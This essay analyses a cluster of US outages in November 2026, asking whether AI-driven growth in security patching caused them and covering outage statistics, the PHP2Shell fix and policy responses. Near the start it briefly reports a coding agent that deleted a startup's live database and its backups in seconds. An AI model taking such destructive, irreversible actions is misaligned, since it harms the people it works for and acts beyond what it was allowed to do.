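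CodeRabbit compared individual changes, which avoids some of that difficulty, but it counted issues flagged in review, not failures, and such an issue might be only a confusing variable name. Woodruff says AI-generated pull requests are often several times larger than human ones. If those in this sample were even 1.7 times as long, they would contain about as many issues per line as human ones, though reviewers would still have more to catch. Both companies also benefit when customers worry about the quality of AI-written code.

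Individual accidents show that AI tools can do serious damage. Woodruff describes an April 2026 accident in which a coding agent deleted a startup's main database and its backups in nine seconds. That agent was acting on a live system, however, so the accident is weak evidence about code that people review before they install it. Outages at Amazon are more relevant, but their cause is disputed. A March 2026 headline on Fortune's *Outage* page mentions a reported mandatory meeting at Amazon about "AI-related incidents." The Financial Times linked outages at Amazon's store that month to AI-assisted changes, according to Woodruff, and Amazon replied that AI-written code had caused none of them.

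### Why a low revert rate can miss a severe outage

A company could also judge AI-written code by its revert rate, the share of changes that developers later undo. If a company uses AI to double its output from 10,000 changes to 20,000 and still reverts 2 percent of them, it undoes 400 changes instead of 200, even though the rate is the same. Each of those changes may have caused some trouble before it was undone.

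The revert rate counts every mistake equally, whether it is a misspelled button or a defect that cuts off email in 74 countries. AI could therefore make disasters more common and still improve the rate by reducing the number of small mistakes.

Severe outages are also too rare for most studies to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one change in 100,000 causes a severe outage when people write the code, and that AI triples the risk to three in 100,000. A study of 20,000 changes of each kind would have an 82 percent chance of finding no severe outages from the human-written code and a 55 percent chance of finding none from the AI-written code. Researchers who found none in either group could easily conclude that the two kinds of code were equally safe.

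Developers also revert only the mistakes they notice. By this measure, Microsoft's July fix would have counted as a success for more than three months. It might not have counted as a revert even in November, because the engineers removed the defect with a new update.

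## Whether so many outages in one week could be coincidence

The known causes of the November outages have little in common. An old defect froze Microsoft's servers, a badly installed device flooded the FAA's network, and patching apparently disrupted the NSA's. Seven organizations may have had unrelated failures in the same six days by chance. How plausible that is depends on how often large outages happen in an ordinary week, which nobody has measured well, and on which failures are counted.

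### Who thinks it was a coincidence

Mark Giles, who directs research at Downdetector's owner, Ookla, thinks the timing was mostly luck. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying, "You always wait for a bus and then they come all at once." Giles saw nothing linking the outages. But Downdetector only collects complaints, so he is better placed to judge how unusual the week was than what caused the failures.

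Chris Krebs, who ran CISA during President Trump's first term, said the events looked connected, "but all the available evidence suggests that they're not," according to *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026), a Washington Post article reprinted by Newsday. He said this on television on the morning of November 17, before Apple's outage and probably before he had heard about the NSA's. Officials who knew about both, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, also said the outages were separate.

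In Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026), an Axios article, two technologists gave reasons to doubt that the outages were connected. The security expert Bruce Schneier said people see patterns "in everything, regardless of whether they're there." That is a good reason for caution, but people also notice real patterns. Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, said the incidents had very little in common and were cascading failures, which have been a problem for decades. In a cascading failure, one fault spreads to the systems around it, much as a broken traffic light at a busy intersection backs up cars and sends drivers into the surrounding streets until the whole area is gridlocked.

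The comparison fits Microsoft's outage well and the FAA's fairly well. It explains how a small fault grows but not what caused the fault, which could be a rushed patch as easily as an old bug.

The summary of Stanciuc's article on the patching account includes the quotation "Complex systems fail in boring ways." Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who studies outages, had made a similar argument in August, before any of these failures. In *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (2026), Hochstein sorts most major incidents into three areas: saturation, when a system gets more work than it can handle; networking, when traffic doesn't go where it should; and security, when protections block legitimate users. Hochstein expects such incidents to continue indefinitely.

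Microsoft's frozen servers are a clear case of saturation, and the ground stop began with a networking fault. Hochstein deserves some credit for making his argument first, but the three areas are so broad that most outages would fit one of them whatever the cause. For example, a security patch that takes too many servers offline also causes saturation.

### How often large outages happen

No US agency publishes a running count of outages, so the available figures come from companies that each count something different. Downdetector calls an outage large if one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. Gioino reports that a little more than one outage a week meets that definition. The week of the November failures had four, and only two weeks in the past year had more, one at Christmas and one in June.

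The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, tracks outages worldwide through news coverage, social media and company statements. In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) count 122 outages in 2025, or about 2.3 a week, excluding the smallest. They rated 34 percent of these, or about 41, as serious or severe, but they expect only 10 to 20 high-profile events a year to cause serious or severe harm. Even within one study, the number of bad outages depends on the definition.

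They also rate the accuracy of public reports as "poor" and warn that their count may not follow the true number of outages. The count rose from 27 in 2016 to 165 in 2019, but they say news and social media have been reporting more outages, many of them trivial.

At the other extreme, Cisco's internet monitoring company, ThousandEyes, recorded 156 outages in the United States in the week ending February 1, 2026, according to WindowsMode's *2026 Global Connectivity Outlook* (2026). At that rate, seven outages would occur in less than eight hours, though most outages never make the news.

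| Who counted | What counted as an outage | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Downdetector | More than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day | A little more than one a week |
| Uptime Institute | Publicly reported failures worldwide, except the smallest | About 2.3 a week in 2025 |
| Uptime Institute | High-profile failures worldwide with serious or severe harm | 10 to 20 a year |
| ThousandEyes | Network failures in the United States | 156 in one week |

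The November week looks more extreme when measured by complaints than by the number of large outages. Downdetector logged 6.4 million US reports in the seven days through November 17, four times the typical 1.6 million. But Microsoft's outage alone drew nearly 3.9 million of them. Without it, the total would have been about 2.5 million.

On Tuesday, November 17, Downdetector flagged problems at 67 US services, compared with 16 on a typical day. No other day in the year had so many, and this is the number hardest to explain as coincidence. Some of the 67 may have been working normally, though, because people often report the wrong service.

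### Which failures belong on the list

The list of outages grew as people paid more attention to them. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine, adding the payroll and personnel company Workday and the AI company Anthropic to the usual seven. Workday's outage began when services at its backup site unexpectedly wrote to its live databases. *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages* (2026), a post by the blogger Michael Sellers, also lists nine, but with Amazon Web Services instead of Anthropic. An earlier list in the same post omits Amazon and has eight.

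Downdetector's threshold for a large outage gives a much shorter list. It would exclude Marriott's outage, which drew only hundreds of complaints, and the NSA's, because its employees are unlikely to report a classified network to a public website.

#### The argument against coincidence

Sellers makes the most detailed case that the cluster was not a coincidence. The post counts only significant disruptions at nationally important institutions, and counts each underlying fault once, however many services it affects. These rules are sensible, and the second avoids counting Chase's trouble as outages at five banks. Sellers counted nine outages from November 12 to 17. Searching back to August 17, Sellers found seven earlier ones, with no more than two in any six-day period.

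Sellers found seven outages in almost three months. At that rate, nine in six days would be practically impossible by chance, but the search probably missed a good many. At Downdetector's usual rate, the same period would have had about 14 large outages. The definitions differ, since a video game outage can draw 50,000 complaints without being nationally important, but that may not explain the whole gap.

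Sellers's comparison probably also covers the November outages more completely than the earlier ones. In November, reporters were looking for outages and asking companies about them, so even a broken hotel sign-in page made the news. The earlier outages in the comparison are mostly memorable failures of large cloud platforms and air traffic systems. A hotel sign-in problem in September would probably have received little coverage. Sellers also chose the six-day window after seeing when the failures happened, which makes the cluster look as tight as possible.

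### A worked example

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of a certain number of events in a fixed period, assuming they happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is λ a week, the chance of exactly *k* events in a given week is λ^*k* × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!, where e is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*.

Suppose, for illustration, that two outages of this size occur in an average week. The chance of exactly seven in a given week is then 128 × 0.1353 ÷ 5,040, or about 0.34 percent. Adding the chances of eight, nine and so on gives about 0.45 percent for seven or more. Over a year of 52 weeks, the chance that at least one week has seven or more is about 21 percent.

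| Assumed average per week | Seven or more in a given week | Seven or more in some week of a year | Five or more in some week of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 0.4% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.45% | 21% | 94% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 83% | Almost 100% |

A week like this would happen about once in 230 years if such outages averaged one a week, and in most years if they averaged three. The published figures don't show which average is right, because nobody has counted outages using a definition that covers Marriott's website, a classified network and a nationwide ground stop.

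The last column shows how much the chance of so many outages in one week depends on which ones are counted. Excluding Marriott and United as too minor cuts the count from seven to five, which raises the chance. But similar failures then have to be excluded from the average too, which lowers it again.

The table uses fixed calendar weeks, but the November outages fell across two of them, with two in the week that ended on Saturday, November 14, and five in the next. If any seven days in a row count, the chance of seven or more outages at some point in a year is roughly 50 percent with an average of two a week, and about 2 percent with an average of one.

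Ookla analyst Luke Kehoe told Walker that Downdetector records five major outages in a typical 30-day period, or about 1.2 a week. At that rate, a week with four or more should come once or twice a year, so the November week was unusual but not remarkable. The 30-day period that included it was not busy, because October had been quiet.

But a week with five or more should come only about once in three years, and Downdetector recorded two such weeks in the past year. Two weeks are not much evidence, but they suggest that large outages cluster more than they would under a Poisson distribution. If so, clusters like November's are more common than the table implies, and the outages are not fully independent.

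### How many outages normally follow a change

At least three of the seven outages began with a recent change: the ground stop, Apple's and the NSA's. Chase's did too if the FBI official who blamed a software release was right. Changes also cause many outages in ordinary times, so this is not strong evidence for the patching account.

In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 41 percent of respondents named configuration or change management failures as a common cause of major network outages, and 51 percent named them as a common cause of computer system and software outages. Respondents could choose up to three causes, so these percentages do not give the share of outages that follow a change. Google's engineers estimated in their 2016 handbook on reliability that changes to live systems caused roughly 70 percent of outages.

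If half of all outages follow a change, there is a 50 percent chance that at least four of any seven will. With Google's figure, the chance is 87 percent. The number of November outages that followed a change is therefore about what one would expect in any week, and it is weak evidence that security patches in particular were to blame. Hochstein noted on November 18 that the NSA's failure was the only one explicitly reported to involve patching.

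Some coverage blurred this distinction. Walker writes that most of the outages "have been attributed to software patching," but none of the explanations listed just below, for Chase, United, the FAA and Microsoft, mentions a patch.

### How a shared pressure could produce a cluster

Outages can cluster even if the affected organizations share no software, supplier or network. Two unrelated companies may both make more changes to their systems in the same month, and each change carries some risk of an outage.

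A small increase in the risk of outages can make a week with many of them much more likely. In the Poisson example, raising the average from one outage a week to two makes a week with seven or more about 54 times as likely, though still rare. An investigator who looked only for a direct connection between the failures would miss the effect of the higher average.

Security patches are an obvious candidate for a shared cause, since vendors were issuing far more of them than a year earlier. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations joked that Silicon Valley's motto could become "move fast and fix things, but still break them inadvertently," ABC News reports. Patching could explain the cluster of outages without having caused every one, if it raised the risk at enough organizations at once.

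Another possible explanation is that staff may have been hurrying to finish projects before the usual holiday freeze on changes, as Thanksgiving fell on November 26. ThousandEyes figures for an earlier year, apparently 2023, fit that explanation. Its worldwide count fell from 182 outages in the week of November 6 to 97 in the week ending December 3. A holiday slowdown in changes could explain the drop, but one autumn is not enough to establish a seasonal pattern.

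Weaker safeguards could also raise the risk of outages everywhere. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, told Walker that organizations are "cutting out the tests" and other safeguards as they push complex systems to run faster and cheaper. Breck-McKye (2026) similarly argues in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level* that recent failures share no known immediate cause but look "uncannily similar" because the whole way people build software has gone wrong.

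Breck-McKye, a software engineer, published the essay on November 15, before five of the seven failures. It attributes Microsoft's outage to a network configuration problem, an early theory later dropped in favor of the July defect. It also relies on a former Microsoft engineer's complaint that the company had used quick fixes to patch over weaknesses in its Azure cloud platform. That may be true, but Azure's problems don't explain what happened at an airline or a hotel company.

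Long-term data suggest that reliability has not been declining in general. Gioino reports that outages in Downdetector's US and British data have fallen since about 2022, leaving aside the pandemic years. In the Uptime Institute's surveys, the share of data center operators who had an impactful outage in the previous three years fell from 74 percent in 2020 to 50 percent in 2025. Neither trend rules out a new pressure on reliability that began in 2026, because the Uptime figures stop at 2025 and a few bad weeks would barely show in Downdetector's multi-year trend.

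Change records from many organizations, including some that had no outage, would be a better test. If companies installed twice as many patches as usual in mid-November, and those that installed the most failed most often, shared pressure to patch would explain the outages much better than luck. A list of only the organizations that failed can't show this, because it leaves out any that patched just as fast and stayed online.

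## Whether AI is finding flaws faster than fixes can be installed safely

Rushed fixes could be a problem even if they caused none of the November outages. If AI models find flaws faster than organizations can test and install the fixes, hurried patching will eventually break something important. Vendors are certainly fixing far more flaws than they did a year ago. It is much less clear that the extra fixes have led to more outages, because nobody publishes a count of outages that patches caused.

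### How fast the number of fixes has grown

Microsoft's October 2026 update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Stanciuc cites. Other counts for the October 2025 update range from 157, in DShield's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday October 2025* (2025), to 175, in an article by Çıtak (2025). DShield's count is lower because it leaves out flaws in Microsoft's cloud systems and in other developers' software. Counts for 2026 also vary, but a 10 percent difference is small compared with an eightfold increase.

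The choice of month matters more, because the October 2025 update was unusually large for its time, while November 2025's was so small that the November 2026 total was nearly 20 times as high. Yearly totals are steadier. Microsoft fixed 1,009 flaws in all of 2024, according to Çıtak. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable says in Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 between January and mid-October 2026.

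Krebs on Security reports that Microsoft credits large language models for the volume. Microsoft had warned customers in July to expect more Windows updates because its AI agents were finding flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026). Neither article gives the share of flaws that AI found. If people working without AI would have found 170 flaws again this October, AI accounts for the other 1,245 or so, or 88 percent. That is only a rough guess, because Microsoft may also have put more people on the work.

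Other developers report similar surges. Mozilla fixed 271 security issues in its Firefox browser in April with help from an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Developments Today's *Record-Breaking Patch Tuesday*. The PHP project's security team published 15 vulnerabilities between July 1 and late October. It also worked through more than 100 reports in that period that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The foundation, a nonprofit that supports the language, links the volume of reports to AI-assisted research. Incorrect AI findings also add to developers' work, because someone has to check each report before rejecting it.

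### When fixes arrive faster than staff can test them

Suppose a company uses all of Microsoft's products and its staff can test 200 fixes a month. The table shows how many fixes would be waiting if the staff tested each one separately and installed nothing untested. The monthly counts come from Infosecurity Magazine for April to September, *Patch Tuesday Fixes 1,415 Vulnerabilities* (Hale, 2026) for October, and the Qualys figure reported by Reuters for November.

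| Month in 2026 | Flaws Microsoft fixed | Fixes still waiting for a test |
|---|---|---|
| April | 164 | 0 |
| May | 120 | 0 |
| June | 200 | 0 |
| July | 570 | 370 |
| August | 400 | 570 |
| September | 974 | 1,344 |
| October | 1,415 | 2,559 |
| November | About 1,200 | About 3,560 |

This company would keep up with testing until June, but by the end of November it would need almost 18 months to clear its backlog, even if Microsoft never released another fix. It could instead test every fix on time by testing less thoroughly, but in a month with 1,400 fixes, each would get a seventh of the usual testing.

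Installing more fixes also raises the chance that at least one will be bad, even if testing stays as good as before. Suppose each fix has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing an outage. The chance that at least one of *n* independent fixes causes an outage is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^*n*, which is about 8 percent for 170 fixes and about 50 percent for 1,400. If hurried testing doubled the risk of each fix to 1 in 1,000, the chance for 1,400 fixes would rise to about 75 percent.

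These examples exaggerate the problem, mainly because fixes come in bundles. Of the 974 flaws in September's update, 723 affected Windows, and Microsoft normally delivers Windows fixes together in one monthly package for each version. The company's staff check whether the payroll program still works after installing the whole package, not after each fix. A larger package needs more testing than a small one, but probably not eight times as much.

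However, bundling makes a faulty fix harder to remove. If one fix stops the payroll program from working, staff usually can't remove only that fix. They have to remove the whole package, which brings back hundreds of other flaws, or leave payroll broken until Microsoft sends a correction.

Some fixes are also riskier than others. In 2017, Frank Li and Vern Paxson studied more than 4,000 fixes in open-source software and found that security patches tend to change less code than other bug fixes. Many are probably as harmless as the one-line length check described earlier. If a few large changes carry most of the risk, a company can lower its risk a good deal by testing those properly.

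Fixes also don't fail independently, because several may change the same component and break it together. If the 1,400 fixes worked or failed in groups of seven, and each group had a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing, the chance of an outage would be about 10 percent instead of 50 percent.

The October record is some evidence against the simplest version of the argument. Microsoft released its largest update ever and PHP's developers issued emergency fixes, but Downdetector recorded few large outages that month. Either most of those patches were safe, or the damage came later, when cautious organizations installed them. The second explanation would fit the November outages, but it implies that those organizations waited several weeks, which makes it harder to say that they rushed.

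### Why most flaws can wait

Attackers never use most vulnerabilities. CISA keeps a catalog of those they are known to have exploited. By mid-October it had added only 26 Microsoft flaws this year, Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Krebs on Security. That is about one for every 150 of the more than 4,000 fixes, although some of the 26 may date from earlier years. Reguly advises companies to patch the flaws in the catalog first.

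Narang makes the same objection to alarm over the totals, telling CyberScoop (2026) that AI "is creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles." According to Hale, only one of October's 1,415 flaws was known to be under attack when the fixes came out. Microsoft rated 85 of the flaws critical, and a team that can test 200 fixes a month could test the fixes for all 85 in less than half a month.

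However, it is hard to decide which flaws to fix first. CISA's catalog lists a flaw only after somebody has attacked it, so a company that waits for a listing may be among the first victims. Severity ratings are an imperfect substitute. The flaw under attack in October scored 8.8 out of 10, so a company that patched only flaws rated critical on the standard scale, meaning 9.0 or higher, would have missed it.

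Bundling also limits how well customers can rank fixes by urgency. They can decide which machines to patch first, and whether Windows or Office is more urgent, but they can't pick 26 fixes out of a monthly Windows package. Ranking therefore works best for software that has separate patches, or for deciding whether to patch a public website or a basement printer first.

The number of flaws that attackers can exploit could also grow. A flaw that nobody knows how to exploit this year may be easy to exploit next year with a better model. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, reports that the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth has warned of a "vulnpocalypse." The exploitation figures so far are less dramatic than that word, but they describe past attacks, many of them by people without the newest models. In June, Narang told CyberScoop (2026) that the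 number of fixes would keep rising as more advanced models became available.

### Patching too early and patching too late

Waiting to install a patch gives attackers more time, but it also lets other customers discover the patch's problems first. Former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

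How long a company should wait before installing a patch depends on how much an outage or a break-in would cost. Suppose an outage would cost $1 million and a break-in $10 million. Suppose also that waiting ten days for tests and for news from other customers lowers the chance that the patch causes an outage from 3 percent to 1 percent. Waiting then saves an average of $20,000 in outage costs (0.02 × $1 million). It is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.2 percentage points, because 0.002 × $10 million is also $20,000.

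Ten days might add much less than that for a server deep inside a private network, but would add far more for a public website with a flaw that attackers are already using. One deadline for every patch is therefore a poor rule, and a company can patch some machines too late and others too soon in the same week.

Steve Beattie and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation in 2002, using records of patches that vendors had to withdraw or correct. They concluded that the best times to install a patch were 10 and 30 days after its release, because other customers had usually found the faulty patches by then. But that advice assumed attackers would take a while to use a new flaw. If AI helps them write an attack within a day, the best time to install a patch is sooner, and customers install more patches before anyone has discovered what they break.

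The same calculation gives vendors a reason to test more. Customers who have to patch on the first day can't learn from anyone else's experience, so the vendor's own tests are almost their only protection.

### The emergency PHP fixes of October 2026

The PHP flaws, which researchers nicknamed PHP2Shell, show how much faster AI can find a way to attack software than people can repair it. They also show that AI does not cause all of the delay in repairs.

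PHP limits how much memory a single request for a web page can use. If a request reached that limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data in memory and later treat it as complete. An attacker could use this to run code on the server without a password. In some common setups, the attack worked before any of the website's own code had run. In a second, similar flaw, PHP could keep pointing to an earlier request's memory after a fatal error, and a later request might then use whatever that memory contained.

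A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, while fixing an issue from an outside audit. An attack was only theoretical then. The security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing websites, creating a new way to crash servers, or requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. The team, which needed consensus to make decisions, couldn't agree, and it stopped and restarted work for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure."

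A working attack developed with AI settled the debate about whether the flaw mattered. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026, and reported the attack 12 days later, on August 11. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Calif's researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem on the same day. The fix took another 71 days, until October 21, even though the foundation made it the top priority for its security staff, who eventually worked through weekends. Pearlman reports that the fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

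A change that large to a program's core would normally need weeks of testing by users. Big web hosts and software distributors got some of that time because the developers gave them the fix early and asked them to keep it secret. Everyone else was supposed to receive it on October 22.

#### How the secret got out

On October 20, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies spread after it deleted the original. Early on October 21, the software company Chainguard released products that contained the fix, which let attackers study it before most PHP users could install it. The foundation published the fix the same day, one day ahead of schedule, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

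Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up and that the decision was wrong. But at least one attacker seems to have known something beforehand. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fix came out. An attempt isn't a successful break-in, but it means the time from disclosure to first attack, the usual measure of urgency, was negative in this case.

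Widespread attempts to exploit PHP2Shell began shortly after the patches came out, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). A researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server set up as bait with $2,000 in Bitcoin (Deniz, 2026, *php2shell*).

#### What website operators had to do

Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21. That was a reasonable precaution for a site that could close for a day, but a bank could not do the same. Many operators spent the day on simpler problems than testing. According to InfoQ, they had to find out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had installed.

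Deniz, a web developer, says his team secured more than 300 websites within 24 hours. His post is partly an advertisement for the tool that listed which version of PHP each server ran. But his explanation is believable, because a complete list and an automated way to install updates would let the team start immediately instead of searching for affected machines. Ordinary websites are also much easier to patch than a network that combines new software with programs from the 1990s.

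Old versions of PHP were the bigger difficulty. Greig cites an analysis that found PHP on 5.1 million internet addresses. At least 758,000 of them, or about 15 percent, used versions that no longer receive regular updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Deniz notes that PHP's developers published minimal fixes for three of the unsupported versions, but system owners had to build them into PHP themselves. For most owners, the realistic choice was to upgrade to a newer version, which was riskier than applying a minimal fix.

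#### Whether the alarm was justified

The disaster many people feared did not happen, and Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, admits expecting a first wave of mass break-ins and attributes their absence to the early distribution of the fix and to luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. The leaked reports had also given the flaws the maximum severity score of 10.0, when the actual score was 9.2.

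But the week may have been quiet because people patched quickly, so it doesn't prove that they could safely have waited. Hackers linked to China did use the flaws within days. Given what operators knew, patching a public website on October 21 was the right decision.

The fix seems to have broken little at first, which matters for the claim that rushed patches caused the outages. Operators added more than 10,000 lines of new code to software that many websites use, often within hours of the release, and Whittaker's list of lessons nine days later includes no sites that failed because of it. The one major outage that a senior official has publicly tied to PHP patches, at the NSA, came almost four weeks after the release. A well-tested patch can apparently be installed very hastily without breaking much, at least on ordinary websites. The ten weeks of work before the release probably helped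 more than anything operators could have done on release day.

PHP's developers did not treat every flaw as an emergency, either. A few days later, experts described another flaw that could let attackers run code, and the developers did not issue an emergency patch for it, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*.

### What CrowdStrike's update broke in July 2024

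The best-known case of a security update causing mass outages came two years earlier, when CrowdStrike updated its Falcon software. That update did not involve an AI-found flaw. Falcon monitors Windows computers for signs of an attack. It runs in the core of Windows, where a serious error crashes the whole computer instead of a single program.

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small file that specified what suspicious behavior Falcon should look for. The file required 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. The mismatch was a latent defect, like the one in Microsoft's email gateways. It had existed since February but caused no trouble because earlier files had not used the last item. CrowdStrike's automatic check should have caught it, but the check was built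 on the same wrong assumption that Falcon would supply 21 items.

Computers at airlines, hospitals and banks failed within minutes. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because it had trouble restarting the system that assigns crews.

Many customers had set Falcon to stay one version behind so that others would find any problems first. But that setting applied only to the program, not to its detection files. CrowdStrike sent those to everybody at once, because a file that describes a new kind of attack is most useful while the attack is new. The company had decided years earlier that this kind of update was too urgent, and apparently too safe, to release in stages, and nobody was panicking or working through a backlog that morning.

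The file did not repair a vulnerability, so it was not strictly a patch, and the case fails the second and third questions of the four-link test. It still supports part of the general argument, because organizations make exceptions to their own safeguards for security updates, and one exception can be enough to cause an outage. If AI-found flaws lead them to make more exceptions, the risk depends less on the number of fixes than on how many skip the usual stages.

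A staged rollout doesn't have to be slow. CrowdStrike's faulty Falcon file crashed machines almost at once. If the company had first sent it to 1 percent of customers and waited an hour, it would have seen the crashes and spared nearly everyone else. Staging would have helped less with a defect like Microsoft's, which appeared only after months and under an unusual load.

### Whether AI can speed up the repairs too

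AI can also write and test fixes, so the gap between finding and fixing flaws may not last. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, a US defense research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 flaws planted in real programs and fixed 43. Models have improved a great deal since then. Krebs on Security presumes that AI also deserves credit for many of Microsoft's patches.

Writing the patch was never the slowest part. AI helps PHP's security team check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. The team spent much of its time deciding which repair would do the least damage to other people's software.

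AI could help more with testing by running thousands of ordinary tasks before and after a patch and reporting any differences. This requires a copy of the system to test on, which many legacy systems lack, so it would help least in the organizations where patching is most dangerous. People also have to restart the machines, watch them, and take responsibility if they fail. Bank of America assigned 4,000 people to flaws that an AI model had exposed, which suggests that, for now, faster discovery is creating work for people more quickly than AI can take it over.

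Another objection is that these systems were fragile long before AI began searching them for flaws. *Tech outages are “gentle” compared to what could come* (Backus, 2026) cites Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, who wrote that each of the November failures showed how a "small piece" can bring down a large system. CrowdStrike's 2024 failure supports that view. But fragility and frequent patches make each other's effects worse. If a system fails after one change in 500, and its owner makes ten changes a year, it will fail about once in 50 years. With 100 changes a year, it will fail about once in five. The owner could blame either the system's fragility or the pace of change, and reducing either would help.

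The surge may also ease, as Cliff Steinhauer predicts in Forlini's article. Microsoft's total fell in November, from about 1,400 to about 1,200, but it also fell in August and then more than doubled in September.

Old code contains a limited number of flaws, which favors Steinhauer's view. But developers keep adding new code, and each stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed. PHP's developers had their code scanned with Mythos earlier this year, and OpenAI was still reporting new ways to exploit the memory problem on September 18. If a new model searched a program that earlier models had already searched and found very little, that would be better evidence of a peak than one month's lower total.

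## What lawmakers, agencies and company boards proposed

Silverman reports in *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months* that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned in late November that the risk of outages could last for months because organizations are patching "at a pace we have never seen before." Smith's remarks support the general argument about haste, but they don't describe Microsoft's own outage, which came from a fix it had installed in July. Most of the remedies that lawmakers, agencies and security specialists have proposed would make outages shorter or easier to explain, and few would have prevented any of the seven failures.

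### Advance notice of software upgrades

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that industry give advance notice of major software upgrades. For example, a bank replacing its payment software on Saturday night might tell its business partners and the government which services could fail. The partners could then postpone their own risky changes, and officials would know where to look first if payments stopped on Sunday.

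Banking already has something similar. The federal rule that gives banks 36 hours to report serious incidents also requires their technology suppliers to warn them of major disruptions. Suppliers don't have to warn banks about maintenance or software updates they announced beforehand, which gives them a reason to announce them.

Notice of major changes would probably not have prevented any of the November outages, because the changes behind the best understood ones did not look major. Microsoft's July fix had passed its tests, and the device in El Dorado was part of a program with thousands of similar conversions. Companies could report every change instead, but a thousand companies each making ten changes a week would send 10,000 notices a week, more than officials could read closely.

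Notices can also help attackers. If a company says it will patch its sign-in servers on Saturday, attackers know how long they have to break in. Confidential notices would be safer, but they could leak, as the PHP flaws did. Exempting urgent patches would avoid the problem, but it would also leave out the changes that, according to the patching account, caused the outages.

Mullin may have trouble winning support for the idea. Stan (2026) reports in *Mullin faces internal criticism over outage claims* that some in the administration have quietly criticized Mullin's theory that AI caused the outages.

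### What members of Congress wanted

Senator Mark Warner wrote on X that AI could now identify vulnerabilities "at unprecedented speed," Stanciuc reports. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for a congressional briefing on the outages that affected consumers, according to Tangle's *Hawley calls for Congress to be briefed on outages affecting consumers* (2026).

A briefing is easy to arrange, and in a closed session Chase or the NSA could explain what its staff had been patching. But the public would learn only what the participants chose to repeat, which is how the patching account itself became public.

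Stanciuc mentions a House bill that may go further. It is probably the one described in Nextgov/FCW's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026). Besides creating the board, that bill would set safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use and have CISA coordinate with technology providers.

The government created an earlier review board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. It studied major security incidents and published its findings. In a 2024 report, the board concluded that a break-in at Exchange Online, the same Microsoft service that failed in November, had been preventable. The board's questions also led Microsoft to correct its public explanation of how the hackers might have obtained a key. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

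A new board could do the same for Chase's "software bug" or Apple's "internal update." It would need authority over accidents as well as attacks, and the power to demand records, which the old board lacked. The dispute over L3Harris's logs shows that a company can delay even an agency that pays it. At the pace of the Exchange Online review, which took about eight months, the new board's findings would also arrive too late for the next few rounds of patches.

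#### Bills about AI

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act in September, before the outages. The bill would create a $100 million pilot program at CISA to give operators of critical infrastructure free access to the most advanced AI models, according to Starks (2026) in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*.

That could help a water utility find a flaw before an attacker does, but it could also make the patching problem worse. A utility with two technicians and an AI model may find 50 flaws in a week and still need months to test the fixes. The program would be safer if some of the money went to test systems and to people to install the patches.

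House Democrats promised investigations and new rules for AI companies at a December 2 hearing, after a series of hacks by AI agents. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan proposal that would require developers to publish and enforce safety frameworks and would penalize violations. The act would not have removed the defect in Microsoft's servers or stopped the faulty installation in Arkansas.

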